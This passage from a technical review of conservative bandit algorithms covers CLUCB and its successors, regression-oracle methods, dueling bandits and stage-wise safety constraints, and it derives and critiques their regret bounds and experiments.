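The left side is the minimum budget the learner has saved by following the baseline. The first term on the right covers how far the candidates may fall short of the best actions, plus the check's allowance for uncertainty. The second term appears because the reward the constraint requires in each round is at least Δ_min + αb_min below the best action's reward.

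The first term grows only slightly faster than √N, and the second grows like N. The right side therefore has a maximum, which doesn't depend on the total number of rounds, T. Dividing it by αb_min limits the number of baseline rounds:

N₀ ≤ 114 d² (S + σ)² ℓ² / ( αb_min (Δ_min + αb_min) ), where ℓ = ln( 62d(S + σ) / (√δ (Δ_min + αb_min)) ).

After that many baseline rounds, the budget is always large enough to allow the candidate. A manager may have to wait a long time, but the total reward lost by waiting doesn't keep growing.

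### The regret bound

The regret has two parts. In the rounds when CLUCB plays its candidate, it chooses like ordinary linear UCB and has the same kind of regret. In each baseline round it loses at most Δ_max, the largest gap between the baseline's action and the best one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is therefore at most of order

d ln(T/δ) √T + CΔ_max / (αb_min), with C = 1 + 114 d² (S + σ)² ℓ² / (Δ_min + αb_min).

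| Quantity | Meaning | Effect on the safety term when it increases |
|---|---|---|
| d | Number of features | Rises with d², because the learner has more weights to estimate |
| S, σ | Largest length of θ*, noise scale | Rises, because the ellipsoid is wider |
| α | Slack | Falls, because the budget grows faster |
| b_min | Baseline's lowest expected reward | Falls, for the same reason |
| Δ_min | Smallest gap to the best action | Falls, because good candidates add more to the budget |
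| Δ_max | Largest gap to the best action | Rises, because each baseline round can cost more |
| δ | Failure probability | Falls slightly, through the logarithm ℓ |

The preprint has a misprint in this bound that divides the safety term by Δ_min + αb_min twice, once in C and once outside it. When this sum is 0.05, the term is 20 times too large. Garcelon and colleagues report the misprint and note that the denominator in C should be 1. The published paper instead divides only in C, as above.

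Kazerouni and colleagues present their constant safety term as an improvement on the bound of Wu and colleagues, in which the safety term grows logarithmically with T. The improvement holds for a fixed δ. But a high-probability bound doesn't limit regret in the cases where it fails, so a company that wants a bound on expected regret has to choose a smaller δ for longer runs. With δ = 1/T, the safety term grows like (log T)².

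The constant is also very large. With two features, α = 0.1, a baseline that always earns 0.5, and Δ_min = 0, the formula allows up to 66 million baseline rounds. Like the bound for Conservative UCB, it is more useful for showing how the number of baseline rounds depends on the problem than for planning an experiment.

Yang and colleagues later proved the first lower bound for conservative linear bandits. If the baseline always earns μ₀ and is always Δ₀ below the best action, the regret on some problem must be at least of order

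d√T + d²Δ₀ / ( αμ₀ (αμ₀ + Δ₀) ).

CLUCB's bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. The match is less exact when contexts change, because the bound depends on both the largest and smallest gaps across contexts. If a baseline is perfect for some queries and poor for others, the smallest gap, Δ_min, is 0, so the large gaps don't improve the bound. The bound has d² where the result for K separate actions has K. Exploring safely therefore adds less regret with a linear model of 10 features (d² = 100) than with a few hundred unrelated actions, but more than with 50.

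### When the learner doesn't know the baseline's reward

Kazerouni and colleagues propose a second algorithm, CLUCB2, for when the learner still knows which action the baseline would take, and therefore that action's features, but has to estimate its reward.

A baseline round still adds α times the baseline's reward to the budget. In any other round, the learner earns the candidate's reward, and the constraint requires (1 − α) times the reward of the baseline action it replaced. CLUCB2 therefore plays the candidate if

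(lowest total for the candidates) + α × (lowest total for the baseline actions it played) ≥ (1 − α) × (highest total for the baseline actions it replaced).

The candidates include the new one, and the replaced actions include the baseline's action in the current round. The algorithm computes all totals from the ellipsoid, which now uses data from every round. It still needs b_min as an input. If the ellipsoid's lowest total for the baseline rounds averages less than b_min per round, the algorithm uses b_min for each of those rounds instead.

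Regret still grows at the same rate in T, but the safety term is now of order d²Δ_max/(αb_min)², ignoring logarithms and the factors S and σ. The smallest gap, Δ_min, no longer reduces this term. That change alone triples the term when αb_min = 0.05 and Δ_min = 0.1. The constant in front also rises from 114 to 256. The proof requires each confidence set to lie inside the previous one, so the learner must discard any θ that an earlier ellipsoid excluded. Kazerouni and colleagues expect the sets to nest automatically once there are enough data.

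CLUCB2's check is stricter than it needs to be because it uses one θ for the lowest totals and a different one for the highest, although only one θ can be true. If each candidate differs from the baseline's action only in its last result, most features are the same on both sides, and an error in their weights affects both totals. Using one worst-case θ for the difference between the totals would cancel most of this uncertainty, much as it does for SEA's two separate bounds.

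### Counting the rewards already received

Garcelon and colleagues found that CLUCB and Conservative UCB often follow the baseline for much longer than necessary. To find out why, they gave Conservative UCB an oracle that checked the constraint with the true expected rewards. Its regret was then almost as low as that of UCB without any constraint. Most of Conservative UCB's extra regret in that simulation therefore came from its pessimistic estimate of the budget rather than from the constraint itself.

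CLUCB estimates the past total from the model, although the learner has already received those rewards. Garcelon and colleagues add up the received rewards instead. Their sum differs from the expected total only by noise, and the noise terms form a martingale. By Freedman's inequality, a standard result about such sums, the difference after N rounds of exploring is at most

σ √(2NL) + (2/3)L, with L = ln(3N²/δ),

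with probability at least 1 − δ. The new check subtracts this amount from the rewards received. It needs the ellipsoid only for the next action, whose lower bound it never lets fall below 0.

The new allowance doesn't depend on the number of features d, whereas CLUCB's grows like √d. After 1,000 rounds of exploring with δ = 0.05, the new allowance is 107 clicks. CLUCB's was 115 in the earlier example with two features, so the change hardly matters there. With 35 rankings, each with its own feature and shown equally often, CLUCB's allowance rises to about 470, while the new one is still 107. If the baseline adds 0.05 clicks per round to the budget, accumulating the difference takes about 7,300 rounds.

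The safety guarantee now relies on two bounds, each with failure probability δ. Garcelon and colleagues state that the constraint holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but the two failure probabilities add up to 2δ. Using δ/2 for each bound restores the stated guarantee and barely widens the bounds.

### Choosing among all safe actions

CLUCB chooses between only two actions in each round, its candidate and the baseline's action. The algorithm from Garcelon and colleagues checks every action for safety and plays the safe one with the highest upper bound on reward. It follows the baseline only if no safe action has an upper bound above the baseline's known reward.

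Suppose the baseline earns 0.5, α = 0.1, and the lower bound on the budget is 0.20. Playing an action changes this bound by the lower bound on that action's reward minus 0.45.

| Action | Confidence bounds | Lower bound on the budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | 0.10 to 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Ranking 2 | 0.30 to 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Ranking 3 | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.25 |

CLUCB's candidate is ranking 1, which fails the check, so CLUCB follows the baseline and learns nothing. Wu and colleagues suggest playing the action with the highest lower bound, which here is ranking 3. It adds the most to the budget but can't be much better than the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues' rule chooses ranking 2, which is safe and might be very good.

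Garcelon and colleagues also call their algorithm CLUCB2, short for Conservative Constrained LinUCB, but it is unrelated to the CLUCB2 of Kazerouni and colleagues. It assumes that the baseline's total reward is known, although Garcelon and colleagues note that it can be adapted to estimate that reward. Checking every action adds little computing time, because both algorithms already compute an upper bound for each one.

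Garcelon and colleagues couldn't prove that their changes lower the growth rate of the regret. They reduced the constant in the bound on the number of baseline rounds from 114 to 48. But their bound doesn't contain Δ_min, so the older bound can still be lower when the baseline is always far below the best action.

### Checking the constraint only at checkpoints

If a manager checks the total only every m rounds, the learner can count future baseline rounds toward its budget. CLUCB2T, Garcelon and colleagues' version for this case, treats an action as safe if the learner could play it, follow the baseline until the next checkpoint and still satisfy the constraint there. The safety test therefore adds αb_min to the budget for each round left before the checkpoint.

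With a baseline of 0.5, α = 0.1 and a check every 1,000 rounds, the learner can explore freely for the first 100 rounds. Even if those rounds earn nothing, following the baseline for the other 900 gives the 450 clicks the constraint requires. Under the original constraint, the learner would have had to follow the baseline for the first nine rounds.

If the time between checks varies, the learner can use the shortest possible time. If the times are random with a known distribution, it can use a value they rarely fall below.

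Garcelon and colleagues prove that the safety term shrinks and eventually disappears as the checkpoints move further apart. The theorem is again very loose. For the two-feature example, it improves on the ordinary bound only if the checkpoints are more than a billion rounds apart. The experiments show a benefit at much shorter intervals.

### Garcelon and colleagues' experiments

The first test used problems with 10 actions and no features. The actions' click rates were random numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, the baseline was the fourth-best action, and α was 0.05. Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 such problems, ran each algorithm 40 times on each problem for a million rounds per run, and reported results for the problem where their algorithm improved least on Conservative UCB. On that problem, the martingale bound alone reduced regret by 43%. The new choice of action alone reduced it by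 12%, much more than Wu and colleagues' highest-lower-bound rule did. The martingale bound and the new choice of action together reduced it by more than 51%. On an average problem, the improvement was close to the best they observed.

In the linear test, each problem had 30 actions with 100 features, and the baseline was the sixth-best action. On the least favourable of 70 problems, regret was 38% lower than CLUCB's. Almost all of this reduction came from the choice of action, and the martingale bound made little difference. The new rule did at least as well as a version of CLUCB that checked the constraint with the true rewards, because that version could still choose only between its candidate and the baseline. Averaged over the problems, both changes helped. In a separate linear test with the third-best action as the baseline, the algorithm played an action that was neither CLUCB's candidate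 nor the baseline in about 39% of the first 5,000 rounds.

The third test used the Jester dataset of joke ratings. Garcelon and colleagues used 40 jokes and the 19,181 users who had rated all of them, and described each joke by 35 features computed from the ratings. The learner had to learn a new user's taste over 100,000 rounds while losing no more than 1% against the tenth-best joke. Averaged over 100 users, its regret was less than half of CLUCB's. With checkpoints every 5,000 to 12,000 rounds, longer gaps between them brought regret closer to that of unconstrained LinUCB. Early on, the learner's total fell below the usual limit between checkpoints, as this version permits.

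Another test without features varied the time between checks over runs of 20,000 rounds. The extra regret over UCB shrank as checks became less frequent, but some remained even with a single check at the end, because the learner still used a pessimistic estimate of its budget.

These experiments are good evidence that CLUCB wastes much of its budget, but weaker evidence about real users, because the rewards were generated to fit the linear model. Even for Jester, Garcelon and colleagues computed each reward from the user's and the joke's features and added random noise.

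### Uncertain contexts

Sometimes the learner has only a forecast of the context. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a farmer who chooses a crop before knowing the season's weather. The paper's algorithm averages each action's features over the forecast and then follows CLUCB's steps. In tests on a reward model fitted to 2,158 maize yields from 22 locations, linear UCB without a safety constraint had the lowest regret, followed by CLUCB with the actual context and then the forecast-based algorithm.

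In Lin and colleagues' analysis, not knowing the context adds a regret term proportional to the square root of the number of rounds in which the learner explores. That number grows with T, so the analysis doesn't support their claim that the added term is constant. The term doesn't change the overall growth rate, since ordinary linear UCB already has a regret of about √T.

### If rewards aren't linear

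If no weights θ* fit all the rewards, the ellipsoid shrinks around the best linear approximation for the actions the learner played. The resulting bounds can be wrong no matter how much data the learner collects.

Suppose the only feature is a relevance score. Rankings with a score of 1 get a click 70% of the time, and rankings with a score of 0.5 only 10% of the time. If the learner plays both equally often, least squares gives a weight of 0.6, so the model predicts click rates of 0.6 and 0.3. The predicted average is 0.45, but the true average is 0.40. This error of 0.05 per round equals the slack for a baseline of 0.5 with α = 0.1. CLUCB's allowance for uncertainty covers the accumulated error at first, but the allowance grows only slightly faster than √N. After about 2,500 such rounds, the accumulated error exceeds the allowance, and CLUCB can overestimate its budget and break the constraint.

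Garcelon and colleagues' check is less vulnerable to errors in the linear model, because it counts the rewards received and uses the model only for the next action. If the learner replaces that action's lower bound with 0, the safety guarantee no longer depends on the model, as long as the learner knows the baseline's rewards. The learner then has to keep at most one more click in its budget. The regret bound still depends on the model, because a learner with the wrong model may keep choosing a worse action, and its regret then grows in proportion to T.

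## Budget rules for non-linear rewards and for preferences

CLUCB's confidence ellipsoid is valid only if rewards are linear in known features. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) keeps the budget but replaces the ellipsoid with any prediction method whose total error has a known limit, such as a neural network.

### A constraint on costs

Deb and colleagues work with costs between 0 and 1. For clicks, the cost is 1 minus the reward. They require that, in every round, the learner's total expected cost be at most (1 + α) times the baseline's. The budget is (1 + α) times the baseline's total cost, minus the learner's total cost.

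Defining the budget in terms of costs instead of rewards changes what α means. If the baseline's click rate is b, the cost version lets the learner lose α(1 − b) clicks per round, while the reward version allows αb. With α = 0.1, both allow a loss of 0.05 when b = 0.5. When b = 0.9, the cost version allows 0.01 and the reward version allows 0.09. For an advertisement with a click rate of 0.02, the cost version allows a loss of 0.098, which is more than the baseline earns, so a learner that never gets a click would count as safe. The cost version therefore makes most sense for baselines that rarely fail.

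### Regression oracles and inverse gap weighting

An online regression oracle predicts the cost of every action before each round, then learns from the observed cost of the action played. Deb and colleagues assume that some class of functions contains the true expected costs. They also assume that the oracle's total squared error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most a known amount, Reg(T).

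This limits the total error but not the error of any single prediction, so the learner has no confidence bounds for individual actions. It explores by inverse gap weighting instead. Let ŷ(a) be the predicted cost of action a, and â the action with the lowest prediction. Each of the other K − 1 actions gets the probability

p(a) = 1 / ( K + γ [ŷ(a) − ŷ(â)] ),

and â gets the rest. Actions with worse predictions get smaller probabilities, and a larger γ strengthens this effect. The first algorithm, C-SquareCB, sets γ to √( Km / (Reg(T) + ln(8/δ)) ), where m counts the trials, meaning the rounds in which the learner played its own choice. With four rankings, Reg(T) = 1 and δ = 0.05, the probabilities change as follows:

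| Predicted click rate | Probability after 1,000 trials | After 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 3.4% |
| 0.4 | 11% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.8% |

Foster and Rakhlin, whose 2020 method Deb and colleagues extend, showed why this works. In each round, the expected extra loss compared with the best action is at most 2K/γ plus γ/4 times the expected squared prediction error. If the oracle's prediction for a good action is too pessimistic, the learner still tries that action occasionally, and each try adds to the oracle's squared error. The total squared error is limited, so the oracle can't keep making this mistake forever.

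### C-SquareCB step by step

Each round has four steps:

1. The oracle predicts the cost of every action.
2. The learner draws a candidate action using inverse gap weighting.
3. It adds up the candidate's predicted cost, the average predicted cost Σₐ p(a)ŷ(a) of each earlier trial, the known costs of the baseline rounds, and an allowance of 16√( m (Reg(m) + ln(4/δ)) ).
4. If the sum is at most (1 + α) times the baseline's total cost, including the current round, the learner plays the candidate and updates the oracle. Otherwise it follows the baseline and leaves the oracle unchanged.

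The allowance accounts for prediction error, as the ellipsoid does in CLUCB. If the squares of m errors add up to E, the errors themselves add up to at most √(mE), so a bound on the oracle's squared error also bounds the error in the predicted total. The allowance also covers the randomness in the learner's choice of actions.

The constant 16 makes the check very cautious. With δ = 0.05 and Reg(m) = 1, the lowest value the theory permits, the allowance after 1,000 trials is 1,174, even though the total cost of those trials can't exceed 1,000. Until about 1,400 trials, the learner would be less cautious if it assumed that every trial had the maximum cost.

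Garcelon and colleagues' approach for linear rewards counts the rewards received, and it needed an allowance of only 107 after 1,000 rounds. Deb and colleagues considered counting received costs but said they could not then limit the number of baseline rounds. Their own bound on the regret of the trials should make this possible, because it limits how far the received costs can exceed the lowest possible ones. If received costs were counted, safety would no longer depend on the oracle's past predictions.

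The safety proof also has two gaps. Before the first trial, m is 0, so the allowance is 0 and the check relies on a prediction made without data. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 0.5 and α = 0.1. If the oracle predicts a loss of 0.5 for an action whose true loss is 1, the learner can play that action in round 1 and break the constraint.

The other gap arises because the check runs after the learner draws an action and uses that action's predicted cost. When the budget is tight, the check passes actions with low predicted costs and rejects the rest, so the actions played no longer follow the probabilities that the proof assumes. An action whose cost the oracle overestimates may get no trials to correct the error. If the check used the maximum cost of 1 for every action, both gaps would close, because the decision would no longer depend on which action the learner drew. This would require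 at most one extra click in the budget.

Let c_min be the baseline's lowest expected cost and Δ_min its smallest gap to the best action. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, C-SquareCB satisfies the constraint and has regret of at most order

√( KT (Reg(T) + ln(8/δ)) ) + K (Reg(T) + ln(8/δ)) / ( αc_min (Δ_min + αc_min) ).

As for CLUCB, the second term comes from the baseline rounds, whose number the proof bounds by considering the last one. This term grows with T if Reg(T) does, and it is also large when the baseline's costs are very low, because low costs leave little slack. Both terms grow with the number of actions K, so the bound is useful for choosing among a few page layouts but not among millions of rankings.

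### C-FastCB and problems with low costs

The second algorithm, C-FastCB, uses an oracle trained with logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. It also changes the weighting to

p(a) = ŷ(â) / ( Kŷ(â) + γ [ŷ(a) − ŷ(â)] ).

The learner now explores less when the leading action's predicted loss is close to zero. With four actions and γ = 40, suppose another action's predicted loss is 0.1 higher than the leading action's. The learner picks that other action with probability 7% if the leading action's predicted loss is 0.4, and 0.25% if it is 0.01.

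Let L* be the total expected cost of always choosing the best action. C-FastCB's expected regret is at most of order

√( K L* ln(L*) Reg(T) ) + K Reg(T) / ( αc_min (Δ_min + αc_min) ),

leaving out a logarithm in the second term. The first term depends on L* instead of T, which helps when the best action rarely fails. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and the factors common to both bounds, C-SquareCB's first term is 1,000. C-FastCB's is about 300 if the best action costs 0.01 per round, but about 2,600 if it costs 0.5. The two are equal at a cost of about 0.09. C-FastCB therefore has little to offer for typical click data, where even the best choice often gets no click.

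The theorem's rule for setting γ also uses the true costs of the best actions, which the learner doesn't know. Deb and colleagues tuned γ by trial in their experiments. They also tested a substitute based on the costs observed so far, which worked well on most datasets.

### Neural networks as oracles

Deb and colleagues use a neural network as the oracle and update it by gradient descent after each trial. For a suitably constructed network, Reg(T) grows only like log T. With this network, C-SquareCB's regret is of order √(KT log T) plus a safety term that grows like K log T.

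This result requires a very wide network with a smooth activation function, and predictions averaged over about log T randomly perturbed copies of it. It also requires the neural tangent kernel matrix to be positive definite. This matrix records how similarly the predictions for different inputs respond to changes in the network's weights, and it can't be positive definite if the same input appears twice. Deb and colleagues note that other regret bounds for neural bandits rely on the same assumption. A search engine that shows the same result for a popular query twice violates it, unless the features also describe something that changes, such as the time.

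Deb and colleagues ran their experiments with simpler networks, which had two layers, a width of 100, no perturbations and a non-smooth activation function. They updated the networks every tenth round. The theorem doesn't cover these networks.

### Tests on classification data

The experiments used six public classification datasets (covertype, fashion, MagicTelescope, mushroom, Plants and shuttle), converted into bandit problems using the method of Bietti and colleagues. Each action was a class label, with a loss of 0.01 for the right label and 1 for a wrong one. The baseline always chose the same label. C-SquareCB and C-FastCB both had lower average regret than CLUCB over 10 runs of 5,000 rounds each, and C-FastCB did better than C-SquareCB on some datasets.

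Deb and colleagues also compared each algorithm with a version that had no safety check, on four of the datasets and over 100 runs. They report that their algorithms satisfied the constraint, but they show the violation rates only in plots, whose axes have maximums between 10% and 25%.

The regret results support using a non-linear model, but the safety test is weak because the baseline is poor. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label has an average cost of 0.901 per round. Choosing labels at random has the same average cost, so a learner can explore at random without falling behind the baseline on average. With α = 0.1, the constraint permits an average cost of 0.991, which a learner can meet by being right once in a hundred rounds. A baseline that is usually right, such as a production system, would leave much less room for exploration.

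### Making an ordinary bandit algorithm conservative

Conservative UCB, CLUCB and C-SquareCB each needed their own safety analysis. Yang and colleagues replace these separate analyses with one that covers any ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret after t rounds is at most C√t, ignoring logarithmic factors. For UCB, C is √K, and for linear UCB it is the number of features d. The baseline earns a known reward μ₀ per round, which is Δ₀ less than the best policy earns.

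As in the improved calculation for BudgetFirst, a learner that knows Δ₀ can first save C²/(4(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) and then explore freely. For a learner that doesn't know Δ₀, Yang and colleagues propose Lower Confidence Bound for Conservative Exploration (LCBCE):

1. The ordinary algorithm proposes its next policy and gives lower bounds on the expected rewards of this policy and all those it has played.
2. LCBCE adds up these lower bounds and subtracts (1 − α)μ₀ for each one. It then adds αμ₀ for each baseline round so far.
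3. If the result is at least 0, it plays the proposal, and the ordinary algorithm learns from the outcome. Otherwise it plays the baseline, and the ordinary algorithm skips the round.

The printed pseudocode has an error in the second step that would make exploration harder as the savings grow, but the paper's text gives the correct condition. If the lower bounds fall short of the true rewards by at most C√t in total, LCBCE's regret is at most of order

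C√T + C²Δ₀ / ( αμ₀ (αμ₀ + Δ₀) ).

The designer of a new bandit algorithm thus only has to prove a regret bound and supply valid lower bounds. C-SquareCB has the same structure. If C² is K·Reg(T), the formula's safety term matches C-SquareCB's, except that C-SquareCB uses costs instead of rewards and Deb and colleagues replace the factor Δ₀ with its maximum of 1.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* provides one method that works for separate actions, linear rewards and combinations of items. The regret it adds for safety doesn't grow with the number of rounds, T. An extension accounts for the variance of rewards as well as their average.

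### Learning from preferences

Sometimes a user says only which of two items is better, and developers use such feedback to fine-tune language models. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner shows two items in each round and observes which one the user prefers. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb and colleagues assume that each item x has an unknown utility f(x), and that a user prefers x to y with probability

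σ(f(x) − f(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

An item's score is its probability of beating the best item available in that round. The best item scores 0.5, and an item whose utility is 0.4 lower scores 0.40. In every round, the scores of the better items from all pairs shown so far must add up to at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total score.

Any pair that includes the baseline is therefore safe. This makes exploration easier but does not protect the user from a very bad second item. The rule is reasonable if the user can ignore the worse of two search results, but less so if both items affect her.

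CLUCB's check can fail badly when the feedback consists of comparisons. Because comparisons don't reveal the overall level of utility, a lower bound on total utility may stay loose forever. Deb and colleagues construct a problem in which every possible pair is safe, yet CLUCB's check makes the learner play the baseline in at least (1 − α)/2 of all rounds (45% when α = 0.1), and regret grows in proportion to T. This happens even if the learner knows the baseline's utilities exactly. They note that checking the differences from the baseline instead would avoid the problem.

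Their algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, instead measures how far items may be below the best one:

1. It fits the utilities to past comparisons by logistic regression and builds a confidence ellipsoid.
2. It drops every item that is certainly worse than another. The remaining items are promising.
3. Its candidate pair consists of the two promising items whose difference in utility is most uncertain. From this uncertainty, it computes a limit c on how far any promising item can be below the best.
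4. The pair's better item must score at least 0.5 − c/4. If the budget can cover any shortfall from (1 − α) times the baseline's score, MaxInP-BC shows the pair.
5. Otherwise it shows the baseline with the promising item whose difference from it is most uncertain.

The pair in step 5 has at least half the uncertainty of the rejected pair, so the learner keeps learning while it rebuilds its budget, whereas CLUCB learns nothing in its baseline rounds. Comparing the baseline with itself would also give no information, because each side would win with probability 1/2.

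With probability at least 1 − δ, MaxInP-BC satisfies the constraint in every round, and its regret is at most of order

d√T/κ + Δ_max d² / (κ²α²s_min²),

ignoring logarithms. Here Δ_max is the largest utility gap between the baseline and the best item, s_min is the baseline's lowest possible score, and κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible utility differences. If utilities can differ by 5 instead of 1, 1/κ² rises from 26 to about 22,600. Even with a range of 1, ten features, α = 0.05 and a baseline score of at least 0.4, the theorem allows about 1.6 billion fallback rounds.

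For non-linear utilities, BTIGW-BC combines inverse gap weighting with an oracle that predicts which item wins. It can't certify each pair separately, so it compares its accumulated score credits with a bound on total regret. Unlike C-SquareCB, it decides whether to fall back to the baseline before drawing any items, so the draws keep the probabilities that the proof assumes.

Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on 50 simulated problems of 10,000 rounds each. The linear problems had 50 items with 10 features, and the non-linear ones had 40 items with 5 features. The safety ratio is the learner's total score so far divided by the baseline's.

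| | Linear utilities | Non-linear utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Required safety ratio | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest average ratio without a safety check | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Rounds below the requirement without a check | about 100 | about 190 |
| Lowest average ratio with a check | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret with a check, relative to no check | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |
| Regret of always using the baseline, relative to the checked algorithm | 3.5 times | 2.47 times |

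The checked algorithms stayed safe by these measures in all the other settings tested. However, the ratios are averages over the 50 problems, so they could hide violations in individual runs, which the guarantee is meant to prevent. The experiments also used a much narrower ellipsoid than the theorem requires. For MaxInP-BC, the radius was 5% of the theoretical value. Deb and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs don't cover these tuned versions.

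### Can a company know its baseline's score?

The main version of both algorithms assumes that the learner knows the baseline's score in every round. This is less realistic than assuming it knows the baseline's reward. A company may know from years of records how often users click on the baseline's choice, but the baseline's score depends on the best item available, which the company hasn't identified. Running the baseline alone produces no comparisons with that item.

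Deb and colleagues show that a lower and an upper limit on the baseline's score are enough for the learner. The upper limit can always be 0.5, and the lower one follows from the largest possible utility gap. The theorem's guarantees stay the same, but the learner must be more cautious. Suppose the baseline's score is 0.4, α = 0.1 and utilities differ by at most 1. A learner that knows the score can show its first pair once c is at most 0.56, and each fallback round adds 0.04 to its budget. A learner that knows only the limits needs c to be at most 0.2 when its budget is empty, and each fallback round adds only 0.027. Since c shrinks roughly like 1 over the square root of the number of comparisons, reaching 0.2 takes about eight times as much data as reaching 0.56.

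A company could narrow the limits by estimating the score, but the estimates must hold for each round's context and for all rounds simultaneously, so an average win rate over all users isn't enough. The company still has to know how far apart utilities can be, because both algorithms need this range for their confidence bounds.

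## Requiring every single action to be safe

Suppose the standard treatment for an illness works for half of all patients, and a hospital tests alternatives under the cumulative constraint with α = 0.1. After 1,000 patients on the standard treatment, the budget is 50 recoveries. The hospital could then give the next 111 patients a treatment that never works and still satisfy the constraint, even though the earlier recoveries do nothing for those patients.

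The stage-wise constraint rules this out because it applies to each patient separately. With linear rewards, it requires

⟨θ*, φ(xₜ, aₜ)⟩ ≥ (1 − α) bₜ in every round t,

where θ*, φ and bₜ are the unknown weights, the action's features and the baseline's reward, as before. In the example, every patient must get a treatment with an expected success rate of at least 45%. Khezeli and Bitar cite a 2015 review that found no clinical trial had yet used a bandit algorithm, and they suggest that a guarantee for every patient could help to change this.

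### Exploring close to the baseline

Without a budget to cover losses, the learner needs actions that are safe even if its guesses about them are as wrong as they could be. Khezeli and Bitar and Moradipari and colleagues create such actions by mixing. Their learners start by playing

(1 − ρ) × baseline action + ρ × random action,

where an action is a list of numbers, such as the doses of several drugs, and ρ is a small share. The random part points in a new direction each time, so the learner gets data on every feature.

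The worst case determines how large ρ can be. Let S be the greatest possible length of θ*. A random action of length 1 can't earn less than −S, so the mixture earns at least (1 − ρ)b − ρS. This stays above (1 − α)b as long as

ρ ≤ αb / (b + S).

In one simulation by Moradipari and colleagues, the baseline earns 0.5, α = 0.2 and S = 1, so ρ can be at most 1/15. The mixtures earned about 0.475, above the threshold of 0.4.

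As data accumulate, the confidence ellipsoid shrinks and the lower bounds on rewards rise. Each action whose lower bound reaches the threshold joins the set of actions known to be safe. In Khezeli and Bitar's method, once some action's lower bound reaches the baseline's known reward, the learner also starts mixing the random part into that action instead of the baseline.

### A drug in growing doses

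In one dimension, the learner chooses what share x of a new drug to mix into the standard treatment. The success rate is 0.5(1 − x) + θx, where θ is the new drug's success rate. Suppose θ is 0.8, but at first the learner knows only that it can't be below 0. With a threshold of 0.45, the largest safe share is 10%, as in the earlier example of mixed treatments. If the data show that θ is at least L, the largest safe share rises to 0.05/(0.5 − L), reaching 100% when L is 0.45.

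The table assumes that the learner always gives the largest safe share, that the results match their expected values, and that L lies three standard errors below the estimate.

| Lower bound L on the new drug's success rate | Largest safe share | Patients treated so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 350 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 550 |
| 0.40 | 50% | 630 |
| 0.45 | 100% | 640 |

The first step takes the longest because the information from each patient is proportional to x². Once the lower bound rises above 0, the dose goes up and each patient provides more information. A learner that stayed at 10% would need about 1,840 patients in total to reach the last row. A learner that could give the full dose from the start would need 19, but it would expose those patients to a drug that might not work at all. If θ were 0.2 instead of 0.8, a correct lower bound could never exceed 0.2, so no patient would get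 a share above 17%.

Halving the slack to α = 0.05 also halves the initial share, and the first step then takes about 1,400 patients. With no slack, the safe share is 0 and the learner finds out nothing about the drug, so Khezeli and Bitar require the threshold to be strictly below the baseline's known reward.

### How long the learner stays near the baseline

Both methods have regret that grows only slightly faster than √T. Khezeli and Bitar prove that their learner's expected regret is at most of order √T log T. Moradipari and colleagues prove the same rate, with high probability, for a UCB version of their algorithm, and √T (log T)^(3/2) for one that uses Thompson sampling.

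The methods differ more in how often they play mixtures near the baseline. When Khezeli and Bitar's learner isn't playing a mixture, it plays the action that currently looks best, provided that the lower bound on its reward reaches the threshold. This choice involves no deliberate exploration, so the learner must keep returning to the mixtures, in about √T rounds in total. Moradipari and colagues' learner also explores among the safe actions, and needs the mixtures only until it has established that the best action is safe. The best action earns at least as much as the baseline, so its reward is at least αb above the threshold. The action enters the safe set once the uncertainty about its reward is smaller than that margin, which takes a number of mixture rounds that grows only like log T.

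However, the constants are large. If the baseline might be nearly optimal, halving α multiplies the bound on mixture rounds by up to 16, because both the share ρ and the margin shrink. Even in the simulation above, where the best action earns 0.64, the rule as printed would keep the learner near the baseline for at least 30,000 rounds. Moradipari and colleagues report higher rewards within the first 3,000, so they presumably used a looser rule.

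When the learner has to estimate the baseline's reward, it replaces bₜ in the constraint with an upper bound. In Moradipari and colleagues' analysis, this multiplies the main term in the bound on the number of mixture rounds by (2 − α)², which is 3.24 when α = 0.2.

Khezeli and Bitar compared their algorithm with CLUCB, which satisfies only the cumulative constraint, in 250 simulated runs. The baseline's reward was 2.24, the best action's was 2.4, and the threshold was 1.79. Their algorithm stayed above the threshold in every run, while CLUCB fell below it early on. Because of the stricter constraint, their algorithm's regret at first grew faster than CLUCB's.

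### Actions that cannot be mixed

Mixing works for drug doses because every point between two treatments is also a possible treatment. Khezeli and Bitar's proof requires the set of actions to be an ellipsoid, and Moradipari and colleagues extend the method to convex sets, which contain every point between any two of their members. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) show in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* that the set only has to contain the straight line from the safe action to each of the other actions.

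A search engine has no such lines, because it can't show a user nine tenths of one ranking and one tenth of another. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that if the actions are also unrelated, so that data on one don't help estimate the others, no learner can explore and keep every action safe with high probability.

A page that shows several items offers a substitute for mixing, since the learner can replace one item and keep the rest. Katariya, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving*, use this for pages of K items. Their algorithm works in cycles:

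1. It puts together the most promising page, using the items' upper confidence bounds.
2. It puts together a cautious page. Items from the baseline page enter with their known rewards, and all others with their lower bounds.
3. It pairs each item on the cautious page with one on the promising page.
4. Over the next K rounds, it shows the cautious page with one item at a time replaced by its partner.

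If ten products each bring in a tenth of the clicks, a replacement that nobody clicks on reduces the page's clicks by a tenth, which is just within the limit for α = 0.1. If one product brings in 30% of the clicks, replacing it could reduce them by 30%, so swapping a single item isn't always a small risk. The cautious page improves over time because a new item gets a permanent place once its lower bound is high enough.

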